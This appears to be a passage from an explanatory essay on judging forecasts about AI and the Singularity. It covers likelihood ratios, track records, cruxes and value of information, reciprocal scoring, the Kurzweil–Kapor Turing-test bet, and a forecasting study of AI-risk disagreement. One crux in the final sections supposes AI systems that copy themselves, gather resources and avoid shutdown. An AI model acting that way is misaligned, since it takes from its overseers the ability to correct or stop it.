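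If the same is true outside religion, belief in the Singularity will probably outlast its missed dates, because it doesn't depend on one person's authority. It has already outlasted Good's date, which is reasonable because his argument for an intelligence explosion never depended on that date. The direction in which forecasters move their dates is more revealing. A prophet whose date has passed can only choose a later one, but the researchers in the AI Impacts survey and *AI 2027*'s lead author both moved their dates earlier after seeing new AI systems. They may have overreacted, but they weren't just rescuing a failed prediction.

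## Tests that separate a founded expectation from speculation

Equations, surveys, stories and visions are very different grounds for belief, but readers can ask the same five questions about any of them:

1. Is the claim resolvable?
2. Did its author fix it before the outcome, with few adjustable choices?
3. Would the source have said something different if the claim were false?
4. Has the source beaten a simple baseline on earlier questions?
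5. Is it independent of the other sources that people cite for the same claim?

### Whether there is anything to check

Asking whether a claim is resolvable catches predictions that can't fail. A good way to check is to have a believer and a doubter separately write down what would count as failure. If their answers differ, they will probably still disagree about the result after the predicted date has passed. An unresolvable claim may be true, but we would learn little about whether it is by waiting.

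We can detect hindsight by asking when the author settled on the claim. Publishing a prediction early stops people from changing it afterwards, but it doesn't show how many versions they tried first. A modeler who makes five choices with three options each can build 243 (3⁵) different models. If she publishes only the one that best fits the past, the good fit is weak evidence. She can guard against this by fitting the model to older data and checking it against newer data, as Roodman did with his growth model.

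### What the source would have said anyway

Some people are sincere and certain, but would have been just as certain if they were wrong. The likelihood ratio allows for this:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a claim starts with a probability of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. If the source was equally likely to make the claim whether or not it was true, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 10%. If the source was four times as likely to make the claim if it was true, the odds become 4 to 9 and the probability rises to 4/13, or about 31%. Raising the probability above 50% takes a ratio of more than 9.

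One test of a forecast is whether its source would have made it even if it were false. We can't observe that directly, but past forecasts give a partial answer. Enthusiasts predicted human-level AI within about twenty years in decades when it was further away than that. The same prediction today is therefore weak evidence, unless the person making it can point to something that earlier enthusiasts didn't have.

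### How long a record has to be

A record of correct predictions is impressive only if a simple method would have done worse. The simplest method is to toss a coin, which gets half of all yes-or-no questions right. Suppose a forecaster is really right 70% of the time. We want a test that a coin would pass only 5% of the time and the forecaster would pass 80% of the time. The number of questions needed is about

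n = ((1.645 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.842 × √(0.7 × 0.3)) / (0.7 − 0.5))² ≈ 37

where 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to 5% and 80%. With 37 questions, the pass mark is 24 correct answers.

One famous hit is therefore weak evidence of forecasting skill. A forecaster who is right 70% of the time is only 1.4 times as likely as a coin flip to get a given question right, so one correct answer raises a 10% chance that someone has this skill to about 13%. Famous hits are also a biased sample because, as Wired observed, people tend to remember only the tiny fraction of predictions that came true.

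The figure of 37 depends on the questions being independent, which the four AI questions in the Persuasion Tournament were not. It also depends on a coin toss being the right baseline. If the answer to 90% of the questions is "no", someone who always says "no" will be right 90% of the time without knowing anything. For technology, a better baseline is usually a prediction that nothing will change or that the current trend will continue.

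### When several sources are really one

A source with a likelihood ratio of 4 would raise a 10% probability to 31%. A second, independent source with the same ratio would raise it to 64%, because the odds become 16 to 9. If the second source merely repeats the first, the probability should stay at 31%, and counting both would make it about twice as high as the evidence allows.

Readers can test whether two sources are independent by tracing each back to its data and checking whether a single mistake would undermine both. A dozen forecasts that extend METR's trend would all be wrong if METR's tasks were unrepresentative of real work. Sources can also be partly independent, as when two researchers study the same data with different methods.

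### The tests applied to six sources

In every column of the table, "yes" counts in the source's favor.

| Source | Resolvable? | Fixed early, with few choices? | Would differ if false? | Beat a baseline? | Independent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster's date | Yes | Yes, three fitted constants | Partly | At first, on population totals | Mostly |
| Vinge's range | Partly, no agreed finish line | Yes | Partly | No scored record | Partly, builds on Good |
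| Lilly's vision | Partly, most dates are far off | Mostly | Probably not | No | No, echoes ideas he knew |
| Timewave Zero | The day was, the event wasn't | No | No | No | Doubtful |
| *AI 2027* | Mostly | The story yes, its model no | Partly | Not yet shown | No, uses METR's data |
| METR's trend | Yes, up to about 16 hours | Mostly, but the start year matters | Yes, it could show a stall | It is itself a baseline | Yes |

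The tests don't all matter equally, so counting how many a source passes would be misleading. Lilly published his message long before most of its dates, but this doesn't make it more credible if he would have received the same message whatever the future held. A source with no track record, though, may still turn out to be reliable.

Von Foerster's date does well on the tests in the table and was still wrong. A claim that passes these tests is worth checking but may still be false. The population formula and METR's trend do well partly because they are narrow. The formula is about the number of people, and the trend is mostly about software tasks. Anyone who uses them to predict the Singularity needs a further argument, which must be tested the same way.

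### Early indicators

Nobody can score a forecast about the world after superintelligence in time for the score to be useful. People who disagree about such a forecast can instead agree in advance on earlier events that should change their minds. Forecasters call these events cruxes.

Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, measure how good a crux is by its value of information, which is the amount of uncertainty it should remove on average. For a probability x, they measure uncertainty as

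H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x)

This is 0 when someone is certain and 1 when they think the chances are even. If p is the current probability of the main event, q is the chance that the crux happens, and p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities of the main event if the crux does or doesn't happen, then

value of information = H(p) − [qH(p₁) + (1 − q)H(p₀)]

For example, suppose someone gives AI a 25% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. There is a 20% chance of some reassuring event that would lower her estimate to 6.2%. If it doesn't happen, she will raise her estimate to 29.7%. The value of information is about 0.81 − 0.77 = 0.04, or 5% of her starting uncertainty. The event would lower her estimate a lot, but it probably won't happen, and its absence would raise it only a little.

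Good cruxes are hard to find. Dai and colleagues asked eight AI models to propose cruxes for 293 questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events, and measured how far the betting odds moved when each crux was settled. The best models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, did only slightly better than a baseline that used random timing. Newer models may do better. The method also needs a busy market, and it can't show whether bettors were right to change their minds.

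### Conditional questions

To identify a crux, people must answer conditional questions, such as "If AI systems can copy themselves and avoid shutdown by 2030, how likely is a catastrophe by 2100?" Many of their answers can never be scored, because the condition doesn't come true.

Conditional questions can also mislead people choosing a policy. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, gives the example of face masks during the Covid-19 pandemic. A forecaster might believe that a mask mandate saves lives and still predict more deaths if there is one, because governments are more likely to impose a mandate when many people are dying. Similarly, superintelligence by 2035 might seem more likely if governments pause AI development in 2028, even though the pause could delay it, because governments would be most likely to pause when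 progress was alarmingly fast.

This doesn't matter for an early indicator, which only has to correlate with the main event. A smoke alarm is useful though it doesn't cause fires. For policy questions, Karger and colleagues suggest asking forecasters to assume that the government acts immediately and that everything else initially stays the same. This isolates the policy's effect, but if the government doesn't act, nobody can observe what the policy would have done.

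### Scoring forecasters against one another

Karger and colleagues' solution is reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other good forecasters will say. The organizers divide the forecasters into two separate groups, and each person predicts the other group's median forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that this can encourage honesty because, if everyone expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one for them all to give.

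It can also encourage laziness. Imagine that Anna, Bob and Charlie must estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and that they win a prize only if their answers match. If all three say zero without doing any research, none of them can gain by changing their answer alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does careful research, their best strategy is to do it too.

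In June 2021 Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on ten questions about the end of the month, on subjects such as Covid-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. One group could win prizes for accuracy, another could win them for matching a panel of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring), and the third had prizes awarded by lottery. On the main measure, where lower is better, the median scores were −0.53 for accuracy prizes, −0.52 for reciprocal scoring and −0.34 for the lottery. On a second measure, which covered the whole range of each person's forecasts, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than accuracy prizes.

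The result is encouraging, but it comes from questions about events less than a month away. Over longer periods, forecasters may know something important that the other group doesn't, and reciprocal scoring gives them a reason to leave it out of their forecasts. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams that share information. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all 50 miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

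Larger teams can't correct an error that nearly everyone shares. Someone who had given AI a 50% chance of Olympiad gold by July 2025 would have been much closer to the truth than the median superforecaster, but reciprocal scoring would have penalized them for disagreeing. This is a serious problem for forecasts of the Singularity.

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) proposes also using the method to judge explanations and the quality of questions. That might help organizers choose better cruxes, but it would still measure agreement among forecasters.

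### Kurzweil's bet with Kapor

A public bet fixes the wording of a claim and gives both sides a reason to care about it. In 2002 Kurzweil bet Mitchell Kapor, a software entrepreneur, that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. In this test, judges chat by text with a machine and with people and try to tell which is which. According to *Bet 1* (2002), a copy of the official record, the $20,000 stakes go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to Kurzweil's foundation if Kurzweil wins.

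The bet requires a much stricter test than a casual conversation with a chatbot. *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* quotes the rules, under which three judges each interview the computer and three people for two hours apiece, a total of 24 hours. The judges must not know the people personally or by reputation.

The bet's strict terms proved useful in 2014, when the organizers of a different contest announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that Kurzweil was unimpressed, although accepting the claim would have helped his side. He expected a long period of dubious claims before a real pass. The bet runs until 2029 and appears to still be open. Language models that can fool people for a few minutes don't settle the bet, because its judges have two hours to find their weaknesses.

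The winner's reasoning could still be wrong. Kurzweil argued that researchers would reverse-engineer the human brain and use what they learned to write programs that think like people. Developers instead built today's language models mainly by training them on huge amounts of text. If Kurzweil wins because one of these models passes the test, he will have been right that a machine would pass but largely wrong about how it would be built. Passing the test also wouldn't show that a machine was better than people at research.

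Bets also work poorly when one side expects a catastrophe or a world without scarcity. Winning $20,000 is worth nothing to someone who is dead, and perhaps very little in a world where machines make everything. The doubter can pay the believer now and collect a larger sum later if neither has happened, but then the doubter has to trust the believer to pay.

### Which evidence would change minds

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in April and May 2023 to look for the cruxes of the disagreement over whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Eleven participants, nine of them superforecasters, were skeptical that it would, and eleven were concerned. Over eight weeks the median skeptic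 spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. Participants read, argued online and held video calls in which each had to summarize the other's view.

The median skeptic's estimate of the risk rose only from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell only from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the growing attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4, rather than to the discussions. Misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap well, since each side could summarize the other's arguments accurately.

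Participants and organizers came up with about 250 possible cruxes and made forecasts on the most promising. One of the best was whether, by 2030, METR or a similar group would find that AI systems could copy themselves, gather resources and avoid shutdown. A positive finding would worry skeptics, who generally distrusted theoretical arguments but said real demonstrations would change their views. If years passed without one, the concerned participants would worry less. Yet Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

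Other evidence could push the groups further apart. One question was whether at least three of five named AI safety researchers would halve their estimates of the risk by 2030. A concerned participant with the alias Riley would lower a 30% estimate to 15% if they did, and raise it to 33.8% if they didn't. Claire, a skeptic, would not change her estimate either way. Both thought the researchers probably wouldn't do so, so the most likely result was a slightly larger disagreement.

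People can also draw opposite conclusions from the same event. When asked about world economic growth above 15% in a single year by 2070, ten participants said it would make catastrophe more likely, eight said less likely and four said it would make no difference. Some thought such growth would show that people could control powerful AI, while others thought it would show that dangerous AI was coming. Opponents therefore have to agree on whether an indicator would suggest a higher or lower risk before they use it.

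Probability theory also limits how much skeptics can expect to change their minds. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later putting it above 1%, because a larger chance would by itself raise their current estimate above 0.1%. Small expected changes therefore result partly from a low starting estimate and don't show that a skeptic is stubborn.

The study was small, and its organizers chose people who disagreed strongly, so its percentages may not apply to AI researchers in general. They also asked about one crux at a time, and several surprises together might change minds much more than any one of them. But small changes are common in adversarial collaborations. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in them, about 34% of responses reported a change of belief, 24% reported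 none, and 41% called the matter complicated.

The two groups agreed more about the distant future. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI will outperform people in more than 95% of economically important fields by 2100. The median skeptic gave a 30% chance of at least one very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, such as extinction or the loss of half the population, and the median concerned participant gave 40%. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the skeptics expected this in 2450. If the earlier date is right, strong evidence could appear within two decades, so the two groups would do well to choose new indicators every few years instead of using a single set that ends in 2030. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) has opened ten of the institute's indicator questions on AI risk to the public, in a series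 that runs until 2100.
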